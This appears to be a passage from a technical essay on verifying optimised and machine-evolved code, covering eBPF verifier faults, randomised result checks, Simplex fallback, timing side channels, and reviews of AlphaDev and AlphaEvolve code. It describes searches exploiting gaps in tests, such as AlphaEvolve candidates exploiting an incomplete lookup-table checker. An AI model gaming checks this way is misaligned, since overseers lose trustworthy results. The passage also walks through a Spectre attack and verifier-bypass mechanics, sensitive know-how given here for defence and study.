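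Rejections are also hard to interpret. According to *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026), the verifier's error message can point to a place far from the instruction that made the proof impossible. With a tool that locates this instruction, a language model could repair 38 of 75 programs at the first attempt, up from 22 without it. A system that lets a language model optimise eBPF code would need a similar tool.

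### Newer eBPF optimisers

EPSO, by Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), replaces K2's random search with a systematic one that it runs in advance. It stores each improvement as a rewriting rule, which can then optimise other programs very quickly. After applying a rule, it checks equivalence and safety again.

Kops, by Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), removes a different bottleneck, which is that the kernel translates verified eBPF into machine code one instruction at a time. Rotating the bits of a 64-bit number takes one instruction on an x86 processor but eight in eBPF, which the kernel turns into 15 machine instructions. Kops gives each such operation a long form in ordinary eBPF, which the verifier checks, and a short form, which the processor runs. Proofs in Lean show that both forms have the same effect on registers and memory.

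| | Size | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| K2 | 6 to 26% fewer instructions | Throughput 0 to 4.75% higher, measured |
| EPSO | 24% fewer instructions on average | Running time 6.6% lower on average, estimated from instruction times |
| Kops | 12 to 23% less machine code | Throughput about 7% higher in two networking applications, measured |

These figures are for different sets of programs. On K2's set, EPSO's average reduction was 14.4 per cent, only slightly more than K2's 14 per cent. EPSO's overall average is higher largely because of one project, Sysdig, whose programs shrank by 51 per cent.

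Zheng and colleagues also used Kops to replace whole programs with ordinary compiled code. This raised one application's throughput to 2.36 times its previous level, but nobody had proved that the compiled code matched what the verifier checked. The kernel had to run it on trust, which gives up the protection that eBPF exists to provide.

### Faults in the verifier

The checker for Native Client only had to recognise a few patterns. The eBPF verifier had grown to more than 22,000 lines by Linux 6.11, and some of its bugs let unsafe programs through.

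Oracle's *CVE-2026-72111* describes a fault in the eBPF verifier. When a program received a certain kind of return value, the verifier combined the new range with its outdated record of the register's contents. Suppose the register last held 0 and the new value can be anything from −4,095 to 0. The verifier then treats the value as 0. If the program multiplies the value by a million and adds it to an address, the verifier treats the address as unchanged, while the real one may be far outside the permitted memory. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43070* reports a similar fault after instructions that reverse the order of bytes. Red Hat rates that fault as moderate because only administrators can load eBPF programs on its systems.

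Such faults are hard to find by testing because, according to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, *Fuzzing the Verifier with a Test Oracle*, there is typically no visible error when the verifier wrongly accepts a program. Researchers have therefore devised ways to make an error visible. Sun and Su (2024), in *Validating the eBPF Verifier via State Embedding*, found faults, two of which let an ordinary user gain higher privileges. *Finding correctness bugs in eBPF verifier* (2024) reports six critical faults in the verifier's logic, found by generating programs that pass the verifier and watching for errors while they ran.

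Proof has also exposed mistakes in the verifier. *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* reports 27 previously unknown bugs in 16 kernel versions. Vishwanathan et al. found that some were harmless in recent versions because another step adjusted the inputs of the faulty operations so that the errors did not appear. The proofs for arithmetic and jumps now extend to Linux 7.1, but they do not cover the whole verifier.

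They also assume that each register has at least one possible value, but on a branch that can never run, a register may have none. Vishwanathan and colleagues describe a register that the verifier had determined to be exactly 15. On a branch for values up to 10, the verifier computed a range from 15 to 10, detected that the range was invalid, and reset it to every possible number. It then analysed code that could never run, and sometimes rejected a valid program as a result. In one case, Cilium's programs failed to load after machines restarted, and a whole cluster lost its network connection. Rejecting a candidate usually does a search no harm, but a rejection at start-up can stop a service that has no other version to load.

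A verifier that works as intended can still accept harmful programs. *Heimdall* (2026) lists nine classes of bug that pass it. In one, a program that records shell commands copied a fixed-size buffer to the user without filling it. After short commands such as "ls", the rest of the buffer contained what looked like kernel addresses, which can help an attacker. The verifier allows certain privileged programs to copy a partly filled buffer this way.

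### Checking the answer

For some tasks, a program can check an answer much faster than it could compute one, so no one has to read the code that produced the answer. Rūsiņš Freivalds found such a check for matrix multiplication in the 1970s.

Suppose unread code claims that C is the product of two n by n matrices A and B. The test picks a vector r whose entries are 0 or 1 at random and compares

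A(Br) with Cr.

If C = AB, the two are always equal. For a wrong C, take

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), C = (19 22; 43 51),

where semicolons separate the rows and the 51 should be 50. With r = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43), so the test misses the error. With r = (0, 1), they are (22, 50) and (22, 51), which exposes it. Of the four possible vectors, two reveal the error.

The chance of catching the error is at least one half for any wrong C. Let D = AB − C, and suppose the entry d in row i and column j is not 0. Entry i of Dr is d · rⱼ plus terms that don't depend on rⱼ. With the other entries of r fixed, changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes this sum by d, so at most one of the two values can make it 0. After k rounds with fresh vectors, the error goes undetected with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, which for 20 rounds is 1 in 1,048,576.

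Each round multiplies a matrix by a vector three times. For 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, this takes about 3 million multiplications, while computing the product the usual way takes a billion. Twenty rounds therefore add about 6 per cent to the multiplications needed.

The bound holds for every input, including any that an attacker chooses, however many candidates the search tried. Unlike the tests that guide a search, this one runs after the code has delivered C, so the code cannot adapt to it. The bound does require that the code cannot predict r. If the random number generator always starts from the same seed, a search could in principle find code that passes the test with wrong results.

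The program being tested must also be confined. Otherwise it could overwrite A, B and C with zeros and pass every round, because zero times zero is zero. To prevent this, the checker has to keep its own copy of A and B or make them read-only.

### Rounding and problems without a cheap check

With floating-point numbers, A(Br) and Cr differ slightly even if C is as accurate as rounding allows, because rounding happens at different points in the two calculations. The test therefore needs a tolerance, and a safe one can be large. Suppose all entries of A and B are close to 1 and n is 1,000, so each entry of C is about 1,000. In single precision, rounding could change each entry by up to about 0.06. Since r selects about 500 entries of a row, their errors could add up to 30. With that tolerance, the argument's guarantee covers a single wrong entry only if it is off by more than 60. Rounding errors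 mostly cancel in practice, so a much smaller tolerance would rarely reject a good result, but it would be based on experience and the guarantee would no longer hold.

Other tasks have simple exact checks. To check a division, a program multiplies the quotient by the divisor, adds the remainder, and confirms that the result equals the dividend and that the remainder is smaller than the divisor. A sorted list has to be in order and contain the same items as the input. The second condition would have rejected GenProg's empty list.

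Many tasks have no shortcut for checking the result. Checking the output of ReLU takes as long as computing it. For a cryptographic hash, the only known way to check the result is to calculate it again. A delivery route is easy to check for missing stops, but confirming that no shorter route exists can be as hard as finding one.

### Switching to a trusted version

When a check fails, the system needs a fallback. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture for this purpose in the 1990s. It runs a fast or sophisticated component that nobody fully trusts and keeps a simple, trusted one ready to take over.

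Sha explains the idea with sorting. Heapsort is fast but easy to get wrong, while bubble sort is slow and simple. The system lets an untrusted heapsort run for a limited time, then passes the list to a trusted bubble sort. If the list is already in order, bubble sort confirms it in one pass; otherwise, it finishes sorting it. Heapsort can move items only through a small trusted routine that swaps two of them, so it cannot lose or change any.

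Machines that move need an earlier warning. Suppose an optimised program controls a vehicle that approaches a wall at speed v, and a trusted program can only brake. A monitor checks the situation every T seconds. If it waits, the vehicle may accelerate at up to a until the next check, and then needs room to stop with deceleration b. So the monitor has to switch now unless the distance to the wall exceeds

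v · T + a · T² / 2 + (v + a · T)² / (2b).

At 20 metres per second, with a = 2, b = 5 and a check every tenth of a second, this is 43 metres. If the monitor checks only once a second, it is 69 metres. The value of b also has to match the actual braking, because b is smaller on ice and a monitor that still used 5 would switch too late.

The monitor and the trusted program must be able to run even if the optimised one hangs, so they need their own memory and a guaranteed share of processor time. The monitor must also detect an error while the damage can still be prevented. A system can withhold a matrix until it has been checked, but it cannot take back a packet it has sent or a key it has revealed.

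Falling back to the trusted version also takes time. Suppose the optimised code takes 2 milliseconds, the check 1 and the trusted version 10. If the check fails once in 1,000 runs, the average is about 3 milliseconds, but the worst case is 13, which is longer than running the trusted version alone. This suits a server that handles many requests better than a controller that has to answer within 10 milliseconds every time.

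### Letting only speed depend on evolved code

John Regehr, one of Souper's developers, proposed avoiding most of these difficulties by choosing carefully what to evolve. In his view, evolution suits parts that people can check from outside and never have to understand, but not logic that people have to maintain, such as the core of a compiler. He was responding to an early paper on evolving repairs for faulty programs, and first considered allowing evolved code only in non-critical software, but rejected that rule.

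One of his examples is prefetching, in which a computer loads data into fast memory before a program reads it. A wrong guess wastes time, but every later read still returns the right value. Kops includes a prefetch operation. In place of the real prefetch instruction, the verifier checks one that does nothing, and the proofs also treat the real instruction as doing nothing.

His objection about maintenance is weaker for a tool like K2, because people can maintain the source code and rerun the search after each change, as they already do with compilers.

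The argument works best when the search only picks a number from a safe range, such as how far ahead to load data. An evolved program that makes the choice could write to memory as it runs, so it also needs a sandbox and a time limit. Another of Regehr's examples, the order in which a compiler applies its optimisations, is safe only if every optimisation is correct in any order. An unusual order can trigger an undiscovered bug, and the compiled program may then give wrong answers.

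If a prefetcher's choice of what to fetch depends on a secret key, other programs on the same processor may be able to infer part of the key by timing their own memory accesses. The proofs for Kops would not reveal this leak, because they do not model the contents of the fast memory. An evolved prefetcher should therefore have no access to secrets.

Deadlines are a more direct problem, because a late answer can be as bad as a wrong one. Suppose a brake controller has to respond within 5 milliseconds and normally takes 3, and never more than 4. An evolved prefetching policy that lowers the average to 2 milliseconds but occasionally lets a response take 6 would rank higher on average speed, even though the brakes would sometimes react too late.

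## Measuring the code on real hardware

Running a program leaves data in the processor's cache, alters the record the processor uses to predict branches, draws power and warms the chip. Most machine models leave out these effects, so proofs that rely on those models do not cover them. Measurements on a real processor can detect some of them, just as measuring peak memory revealed a drawback of GPT-5.5's kernels that comparing outputs could not.

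### What most machine models leave out

The cache is a small, fast memory for recently used data. A read from the cache takes a few processor cycles, while a read from main memory can take hundreds. Programs on one processor often share a cache, so one program can time its own reads to find out which addresses another has used. In constant-time code, the addresses never depend on a secret, so knowing them doesn't reveal it.

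That defence can fail on some processors, whose prefetchers examine the data itself and, if a value resembles an address, load whatever is stored there. A secret can then affect the cache even though the program never uses it as an address. *SplittingSecrets* (2026) describes a compiler that rewrites a program's memory operations to prevent this leak.

Power draw also depends on the data. Against attackers who can measure it, programmers use masking, which splits a secret bit b into two random shares, b₀ and b₁, with b = b₀ XOR b₁. Neither share reveals b by itself. To compute the AND of b and another masked bit a, the program combines each share of a with each share of b. An optimiser can save an operation by using the identity

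(a₀ AND b₀) XOR (a₀ AND b₁) = a₀ AND (b₀ XOR b₁).

But the right-hand side calculates b₀ XOR b₁, which is the secret. *Efficient and Implementation-Hardened RBLWE on Commodity Cortex-M Microcontrollers* (2026) reports that GCC recombined two shares like this in a masked AND routine. The researchers found the fault by inspecting the binary and replaced the routine with handwritten assembly. The compiled routine still gave the right result, and the fault involved no secret-dependent branch or address, so neither an equivalence proof nor a constant-time proof would have ruled it out.

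Differences in power use can also cause differences in running time, because many processors slow their clock when they draw too much power or get too hot. Two keys can therefore lead to different running times even if the processor executes the same instructions. The Hertzbleed attack uses this effect. Chips also differ between models and, to a lesser extent, between two copies of the same model.

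### How Spectre leaks data from constant-time code

To save time, a processor predicts which way a branch will go and starts executing the instructions on that path. If the prediction is wrong, it discards their results. This is called speculative execution. The Spectre attack, which researchers disclosed in 2018, exploits the traces that the discarded instructions leave in the cache.

Suppose a program contains these two reads behind a bounds check:

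if i < n, then v = A[i] and w = B[64 · v].

The array A has n elements, all public, and a secret key lies somewhere after it in memory. An attacker can choose i and read B.

1. The attacker calls the code many times with valid values of i, so the processor learns to expect that the check will pass.
2. The attacker then chooses an i beyond the end of A, at the position of a key byte. Say this byte is 83.
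3. Before it has finished comparing i with n, the processor guesses that the check will pass. It reads 83 and then B[5312], which brings that part of B into the cache.
4. The comparison fails. The processor discards v and w, but the data from B stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times a read at each of the 256 places in B that a byte could select. Only the read at 5,312 is fast, so the byte must be 83.

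In a model without speculation, the failed check skips both reads. The event list is the same for every key, so the code is constant-time in that model. It is also functionally correct and changes no memory.

A more detailed model can include the processor's wrong guesses. Code is speculatively constant-time if its branches and memory addresses reveal no secrets, even on mispredicted paths. *VellSSLH* (2026) adds this protection to C programs. Programmers mark the secret inputs, and the compiler inserts the protection where a wrong guess could expose them. The model and proofs added 337,040 lines to an existing formal description of LLVM's intermediate language, and they cover only one variant of Spectre.

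### Comparing running times

Measuring how long the code takes requires no model of the cache or the branch predictor. The tool dudect, by Reparaz, Balasch and Verbauwhede, runs a function many times on two classes of input, such as one fixed key and a series of random keys. It then compares the average times with Welch's t-test:

t = (m₀ − m₁) / √(s₀² / n₀ + s₁² / n₁).

Here m is the mean time for a class, s its standard deviation and n the number of measurements. The denominator estimates how much the difference between the means would vary by chance, so a large value of t, positive or negative, is evidence of a leak. Evaluators often use 4.5 as the limit, while dudect reports a probable leak above 10.

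Suppose a function takes 1,002 cycles on average for one class and 1,000 for the other, with a standard deviation of 50 cycles in both. With 10,000 measurements per class,

t = 2 / √(2,500 / 10,000 + 2,500 / 10,000) ≈ 2.8,

which is below either limit. With 100,000 per class, t is about 8.9. This is roughly the default number in *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025), which applied dudect to new signature schemes. The leak is the same size in both cases. Since t grows with the square root of the number of measurements, a leak half as large needs four times as many.

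The same thing happened in one of dudect's own examples, a Curve25519 function with a deliberate leak. After about 10,000 measurements t was 0.36, but it soon rose above 20. For an ordinary comparison function that stops at the first difference, t reached 1,271 after 370,000 measurements. For a constant-time comparison, t was only 2.8 after 70 million measurements.

### Why a small t value does not prove there is no leak

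A test can miss a timing leak because it has too few measurements or because the tester chose the wrong classes of input. If a function is slow only for one rare kind of key, a fixed key of another kind and a set of random keys will give almost the same average time. Dudect's developers answer "Absolutely not" when asked whether code that passes is really constant-time.

A leak can also leave the average unchanged. Suppose a function always takes 100 cycles when a secret bit is 0, and is equally likely to take 90 or 110 cycles when the bit is 1. The mean is 100 in both cases, so t stays close to 0 however many measurements the tester makes, but an attacker can learn the bit from one exact timing. *SILENT* (Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) avoids this weakness by comparing quantiles, such as the times below which 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the measurements fall.

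Total time may be the wrong thing to measure. CRoCS, a cryptography research centre at Masaryk University, notes that dudect cannot distinguish two paths through a program that take exactly the same time. An attacker who observes the cache or the branch predictor might still tell them apart.

The tests can also raise false alarms. The t-test assumes that measurements are independent, but each run changes the cache and the clock speed for the next. An earlier quantile-based tool reported a leak in the mbedTLS library that researchers could not find in the code. Dunsche's group found that successive measurements in the data were strongly correlated, which probably caused the alarm. Their test allows for such correlations.

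The test also lets the tester set a timing difference, Δ, that counts as too small to matter. For a known leak of about 20 cycles in an implementation of the encryption scheme Kyber, the test raised an alarm when Δ was about one cycle but not when it was 100 nanoseconds, or 300 cycles at 3 gigahertz. Some researchers consider any difference below 100 nanoseconds unexploitable over a network, while others think a single cycle can be detected over a local network. The right Δ therefore depends on how close an attacker can get.

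Testers often check the result while measurements are still coming in and stop when it looks conclusive. In *The Price of Peeking*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) used recordings of a chip's electromagnetic emissions to estimate how this affects the false alarm rate. They assigned the recordings to classes at random, so every alarm was false. Repeated checks against the 4.5 limit gave a false alarm in 2.7 to 12.9 per cent of trials, depending on the recording, compared with 0 to 4.7 per cent for a single check at the end. A method that permits any number of checks needed 1.68 to 2.38 times as many recordings to detect a real difference.

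An automated search can also accept code that leaks. If a candidate's leak is just large enough to give an average t of 4.5, about half of all tests will miss it. With ten such candidates, the chance of detecting every leak is about 1 in 1,000, so the final candidate needs fresh measurements.

### Compilers that undo constant-time code

The C standard defines what a program computes but not how long it takes. A compiler can therefore follow the standard and still add a timing leak. The usual way to choose between two numbers x and y without a branch is to turn the secret bit into a mask of all ones or all zeros and calculate

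(x AND mask) OR (y AND NOT mask).

LLVM can detect that this formula is a choice between x and y and replace it with an internal "select" operation. Depending on the processor and later optimisations, the select may become a harmless conditional move, a branch that depends on the secret, or a read from an address that depends on the secret.

In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) searched for such leaks in eight cryptographic libraries. They ran each binary repeatedly in an emulator, changing only the key, and compared the branches taken and the memory addresses accessed. They filtered out leaks already present in the source code, partly with a hand-made list that may have missed some. In *Fun with flags*, Geimer and Maurice (2025) studied fewer programs to find which optimisations caused the leaks.

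| | Schneider and colleagues | Geimer and Maurice |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | Eight cryptographic libraries | Functions from BearSSL and MbedTLS, and short examples |
| Compilers | GCC 5 to 13, LLVM 5 to 18 | GCC 9 and 13, LLVM 12 and 18 |
| Processors | Six types | 64-bit x86 |
| Binaries | 5,716 | 152 |

Schneider's group found a secret-dependent branch in 429 binaries (7.5 per cent) and a secret-dependent memory access in 368 (6.4 per cent). Five of the libraries were affected: HACL*, Botan, BearSSL, BoringSSL and Libsodium. HACL* was affected even though its developers had formally verified that the source contained no such leaks. The total of 13,341 individual leaks is much less informative than the number of affected binaries, because the same piece of code could count more than 100 times in one binary.

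Leaks were more common on MIPS, RISC-V and 32-bit x86 than on the processors in most current computers and phones. They were also more common with newer compilers, probably because these optimise more aggressively. In BearSSL's code for RSA and for elliptic-curve signatures, LLVM 18 added leaks that LLVM 12 did not. The problem persists in later versions. In an example from *obliv-clang* (2026), Clang 21.1.0 turns a branch-free table lookup into a loop that branches when it reaches the secret position.

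Switching off one harmful optimisation does not always remove a leak. In BearSSL's RSA code, LLVM moved a secret-dependent choice out of a loop and turned it into a branch. When Geimer and Maurice switched off that optimisation, another, which processes several array elements at a time, introduced a branch. After they switched that off too, a third optimisation turned a conditional move into a branch. Switching off all three removed the leak.

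Disabling three optimisations in each compiler removed every leak detected in programs with constant-time source. The average slowdown was between 0.4 and 3.3 per cent, depending on the library and compiler, but the results varied too much to show a clear loss of speed. Some of the LLVM settings are undocumented, and a future version may contain another optimisation that introduces leaks. *Constant-Time Coding Support in LLVM* (Alexandre, 2025) takes a more direct approach by protecting constant-time code within the compiler.

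None of these studies examined code from an unrestricted search, which has even more freedom than a compiler to introduce such leaks. Whether a compiler or a search produced the code, people have to check the final machine code, as Mazzucato's group did, and not only the source.

### Testing the leakage model itself

A constant-time proof on machine code is still only as good as its model of what the processor reveals. Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues (2021), in *Revizor*, tested such models against real processors. They state the model as a contract, which lists what an attacker may learn from each instruction. A processor complies if, for every program P, every pair of inputs D and D′, and every initial state C of its caches and predictors,

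contract(P, D) = contract(P, D′) implies trace(P, D, C) = trace(P, D′, C),

where the trace is what an attacker can observe on the hardware. In other words, if two inputs should look the same to an attacker, they must look the same on the real chip.

For example, suppose a program reads A[x] and then reads B[y] if y < 10. A starts at address 100, B starts at address 200, x is 10, and the processor wrongly guesses that y is below 10.

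| Input | Contract without speculation | Contract with wrong guesses | Addresses visible in the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 20 | 110 | 110, 220 | 110, 220 |
| y = 30 | 110 | 110, 230 | 110, 230 |

Under the contract without speculation, an attacker should not be able to tell the two inputs apart. The cache reveals the difference, so the processor violates that contract. It does not violate the contract that includes wrong guesses, because that contract already allows an attacker to distinguish these inputs.

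Revizor uses random programs to look for violations. It generates a short sequence of instructions and a set of inputs, runs them on the processor and records which parts of the cache they touched. It then runs the same instructions and inputs in an emulator that calculates the contract's trace. It compares hardware traces only with each other, so nobody needs to know how the processor works inside.

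Oleksenko's group tested an Intel Skylake processor against a contract under which speculation leaks nothing, which is essentially what an ordinary constant-time proof assumes. Within minutes, Revizor found a violation that was a form of Spectre. The group then changed the contract to allow that leak and looked for others, repeating this until Revizor found a minor variant that nobody had reported. Some proposed defences assume that a write does not affect the cache until the processor has committed to it, and Revizor disproved this on a newer Intel processor.

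An extended version of Revizor tests the barriers between programs, which matters for confined code. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues, 2025) reports running it on three Intel and three AMD processors for a total of 88 machine-days. The tool found four new leaks and gave only two false alarms. One leak exposed data from one virtual machine to another, and another exposed values that the operating system's kernel had recently stored. A sandbox that restricted every memory access correctly might still not stop such leaks. AMD issued four security notices after the researchers reported their findings.

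A Revizor run that finds no violation is evidence only about programs like the random ones it tried and the part of the processor it observed. According to *SoK* (2026), someone must write a new model by hand to test for leaks through other components, such as the prefetcher's tables. *Automated Template-free Synthesis of Instruction-Centric Leakage Contracts for Black-Box CPUs* (2026) reduces the manual work by deriving contracts from tests on x86 and ARM processors. *AMuLeT* (2025) applies Revizor's method to simulated processors, so designers can find leaks before the chip is manufactured.

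### How Thompson's circuit measured time

Thompson's 1996 circuit left a similar question open, since no digital model of the chip explained how the circuit distinguished the two tones without a clock. Thompson and Layzell later investigated by routing internal signals to the chip's pins, monitoring its power consumption, simulating the circuit, and rebuilding it from separate components.

The circuit responds to the length of a single high pulse in the input, which is 500 microseconds for the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds for the 10 kHz tone. The output is correct within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. Yet all the loops in the circuit settle into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds of the start of the pulse, and no activity was detected after that. Something in the chip must therefore keep track of the pulse's length while the circuit appears to be still.

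Neither the simulation nor the rebuilt circuit reproduced this. Thompson and Layzell ruled out several explanations, including self-heating, and guessed that a stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. They did work out that the length of the pulse then slightly changes how one part of the circuit starts to oscillate, and that the rest of the circuit turns this difference into a steady output. The puzzling cells with no path to the output are on or next to the wires that carry these signals. Changing the delays on those wires in a simulation had an effect similar to clamping the cells.

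This partial explanation helped to assess the risk of long-term failure, which testing could not do. Each candidate ran for only five seconds, but a circuit can behave normally for hours and then abruptly change. In this circuit, every high pulse resets all the loops to the same fixed state, so an error in them cannot build up from one pulse to the next. Thompson and Layzell concluded that long-term failures were very unlikely. The argument is not conclusive, because the unexplained effect survives the reset, but it is better evidence than a somewhat longer test would have been.

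The circuit performed worse on another chip of the same type. Heating or cooling the circuit shifted the frequencies it could distinguish.

### Scoring candidates on several chips

Thompson later tried out, on a small scale, his proposal to score each candidate on several chips at varied temperatures and voltages. The chips came from different factories, so a circuit that relied on a peculiarity of one chip scored badly on the others. The first results were preliminary, but he and Layzell eventually produced a tone discriminator that worked across these conditions. They had also let the search use a stable clock signal, so the varied conditions may not be the only reason the circuit succeeded.

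The original search took two to three weeks on one chip. Testing every candidate on five chips in turn would take 10 to 15 weeks, and testing them in parallel requires five sets of measuring equipment and a way to control the temperatures. The search also has fewer designs to choose from, because it can no longer use effects that vary from chip to chip. Those effects may have helped make the first circuit so small.

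For optimised software, the equivalent is to run each candidate on several models of processor and score it by its worst result. This would eliminate code that depends on one model's cache or on what that model returns for a read past the end of an array. The method offers little protection against leaks if the tester measures only average speed, because a shortcut that depends on a secret can be faster on every processor.

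Thompson and Layzell never identified the physical effect that recorded the length of a pulse, but it influenced every score because the candidates ran on the real chip. Measurement can therefore capture effects that no model contains, but only for the machines and conditions tested.

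## Review by people and by language models

A person who reads optimised code can notice effects that nobody thought to test, prove or measure. But reading is slow, and it works only if the reader can find out why each step is there. Google DeepMind's systems AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve have both produced code that people read before adopting it.

### AlphaDev's sorting routines

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes how AlphaDev searched for machine-code routines that sort three, four or five numbers. Sorting functions call such routines very often because they divide large arrays into ever smaller pieces. AlphaDev builds a routine one instruction at a time, guided by a neural network trained on earlier attempts. After each instruction, it runs the routine on test sequences and receives a reward for correct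 output and for shortness or speed.

Tests can be complete for this task. A routine that only compares and copies numbers behaves the same way for any numbers in the same order. Three numbers can be in 13 orders, counting ties, and five numbers in 541, so one test for each order covers every input. Few other tasks allow this. AlphaDev also found a routine three times as fast as the human benchmark for decoding single numbers in Google's Protocol Buffer format, but its tests used 80 inputs that cover common uses, which is much weaker evidence that the routine is correct.

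AlphaDev needed 17 instructions to sort three numbers, where the best human version had 18. For five numbers it needed 42 instead of 46, and for four it matched the human version at 28. The saving for three numbers comes from one step. When the routine reaches it, an earlier comparison has already ensured that B ≤ C, and only A remains to be placed. The usual code computes

smallest = min(A, B, C), middle = max(min(A, C), B), largest = max(A, C).

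Since C cannot be smaller than B, min(A, B) gives the same smallest number with one instruction fewer. A reader can check this argument in a minute and see that it depends on B being no larger than C. If A, B and C were 3, 2 and 1, the shortened step would return 2, 2 and 3, losing the 1 and duplicating the 2.

### The review for LLVM's C++ library

Mankowitz's group translated the routines into C++ for LLVM's standard library. To sort five numbers, they used a version with 43 instructions because it led to more efficient C++ than the one with 42. The complete tests of the assembly code covered neither the C++ translation nor the new machine code that compilers produce from it.

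Marco Gelmi, one of AlphaDev's developers, submitted *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* in January 2022 (Gelmi, 2022). Two days later, Nikolas Klauser pointed out that the benchmarks for four elements were poor and said he had not yet looked closely at the logic. Arthur O'Dwyer considered the poor four-element results acceptable in exchange for faster sorting of large arrays, but he had also only glanced at the code.

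In February, O'Dwyer found that the new code made copies of the object that programs can give the sorting function to define how elements are compared. This object may contain data, such as a count of comparisons. The output would still be in order, but copying takes time, and a count kept in a temporary copy would not reach the caller. An existing test should have detected the copying. O'Dwyer asked why it hadn't failed, and suspected that the test's data never caused the new code to run. Gelmi's revised version, four days later, included changes to that test.

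AlphaDev's assembly compares plain numbers and has no such object, so the fault probably arose in the translation, where exhaustive tests of the assembly could not have found it.

The change was accepted into the library in April. LLVM's *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (2022) lists Klauser and the maintainer, Louis Dionne, among the reviewers. It reports faster sorting of random integers on Intel, AMD and ARM processors. According to Mankowitz and colleagues, the gain was up to 70 per cent for five elements and about 1.7 per cent for more than 250,000.

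Kutenin (2022), in *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond*, attributes most of this gain to replacing branches with conditional moves. The processor often predicted the old routines' branches wrongly, whereas conditional moves copy a value only if a comparison holds and need no prediction. Programmers could have made this change with sorting methods they already knew. The part of the code that most needed explaining was where AlphaDev had saved instructions, and Kutenin expects that saving to make no visible difference in benchmarks, because the processor can execute the extra instructions alongside others.

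LLVM's change log for the sorting code records no fault in AlphaDev's routines between February 2023 and January 2025, but it does record one in a different optimisation of the same function. That optimisation could read outside the array if a program supplied an inconsistent comparison rule. The C++ standard forbids such rules, but some programs had used them without visible trouble until the developers added the optimisation. They withdrew it from LLVM 16 and later added checks that users can switch on.

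Reviewers of a function cannot see how its callers use it. Google encountered this problem when it prepared to replace its whole sorting function, of which AlphaDev's routines were only a part. The C++ standard does not specify the order of elements that compare as equal. Kutenin's team made a test version that shuffled the elements before sorting them, so that equal elements came out in a random order. A couple of thousand of Google's tests depended on the old order, and fixing them took about a year. Both sorting functions met the standard, but switching without these fixes would have broken code that relied on behaviour the standard does not guarantee.

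### AlphaEvolve's chip and GPU changes

AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary search in which language models propose changes to code. In their 2025 paper on the system, Alexander Novikov and colleagues describe how it removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the TPU. The chip's designers confirmed that the circuit was still correct. Tools that Google used later in the design process independently found the same simplification, which is further evidence that it was valid but also means the chip would have had the improvement anyway.

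AlphaEvolve also edited the compiler-generated code for a GPU kernel that language models use, making the kernel 32 per cent faster. Novikov's group compared each version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs, which random tests could not have shown. The LLVM review shows more about how reviewers work, because their comments are public.

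### Encryption code that a programmer has to approve

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with data that it cannot decrypt, but the calculations take far more time and memory than they would on unencrypted data. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve, using 100 TPU chips, took less than 24 hours to reduce the time for a central operation in one encryption scheme from 10 to 4 milliseconds. Two operations in another scheme became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast.

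For the first scheme, the checker encrypts random inputs, runs the candidate on them, decrypts the results and compares them with the correct answers. An early version did not cover every value of a small lookup table, so Gorantala's group extended it to all values to stop the search from exploiting the gap. For the second scheme, the checker compares the candidate's encrypted outputs with stored ones that are hidden from the search.

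A programmer then reviews the best program and merges it into the original library. For the first scheme, Gorantala and colleagues list a separate code change for each of three improvements, so a reviewer can consider them one at a time.

| Change | Time before and after | What a reviewer has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Handle eight loop iterations together | 10 to 7.8 ms | Every iteration still happens, with the right data |
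| Split a large array into two halves | 7.8 to 6.3 ms | The halves cover the whole array |
| Leave out a conversion between number formats | 6.3 to 3.5 ms | The numbers fit the remaining format exactly |

The last change is safe for now because the numbers in question lie between 0 and 255. The remaining format, bfloat16, has eight significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 256 but not 257. If a programmer later changed the scheme so that larger numbers occurred, the shortcut could give wrong results, so someone should document this limit.

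Gorantala's group would like an automatic equivalence check to take over some of this work, but calls that "currently an unsolved research problem". This is a fair description for their code, because the candidates are written in a high-level language and go through hundreds of compiler passes before a TPU runs them. A proof about the source would not cover the compiler, and a proof about the machine code would need a model of the TPU.

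Proofs of equivalence are possible for some optimised code. CryptOpt's checker proves equivalence for integer arithmetic without jumps, and Amazon's engineers have proved it for s2n-bignum's assembly code, where they knew which fast instructions corresponded to which slow ones. LARK does something similar for GPU kernels, ignoring rounding. In each case, people restricted the code or supplied extra information about it.

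Gorantala and colleagues also recognise that a language model could introduce timing leaks, and they chose homomorphic encryption as a first case because the data stay encrypted. The server does not have the secret key, so its running time should not reveal the key. Code that handles keys directly would need timing checks, which these tests lack.

### Removing changes that do not help

An evolved program usually contains many changes that don't affect its speed. A tool can remove most of them before anyone reads the code. It undoes a change, reruns the tests and timings, and restores the change only if the result gets worse. Andreas Zeller's delta debugging speeds this up by undoing large groups of changes at once. If only one of 64 changes matters, repeated halving finds it in about six rounds.

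In 2014, Schulte and colleagues applied this method to programs they had evolved to use less energy. In one benchmark, the useful change skipped a loop that repeated the whole calculation only to make the benchmark run longer. A reader can see at once that this saves energy but would not help a program without the artificial loop.

Minimisation removes useless changes along with their side effects, such as a stray write that no test detected, but it keeps any side effects that produce the gain. If a program is faster because the search deleted a safety check, the deletion remains, but a reviewer is more likely to notice it among three changes than among 60.

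Small losses can add up unnoticed, as in Thompson's clamping procedure. Suppose each of 30 changes saves 0.5 per cent of the running time and the tool cannot detect differences below 1 per cent. It may discard all 30, although together they save about 14 per cent. Comparing every version with the fully optimised program avoids this.

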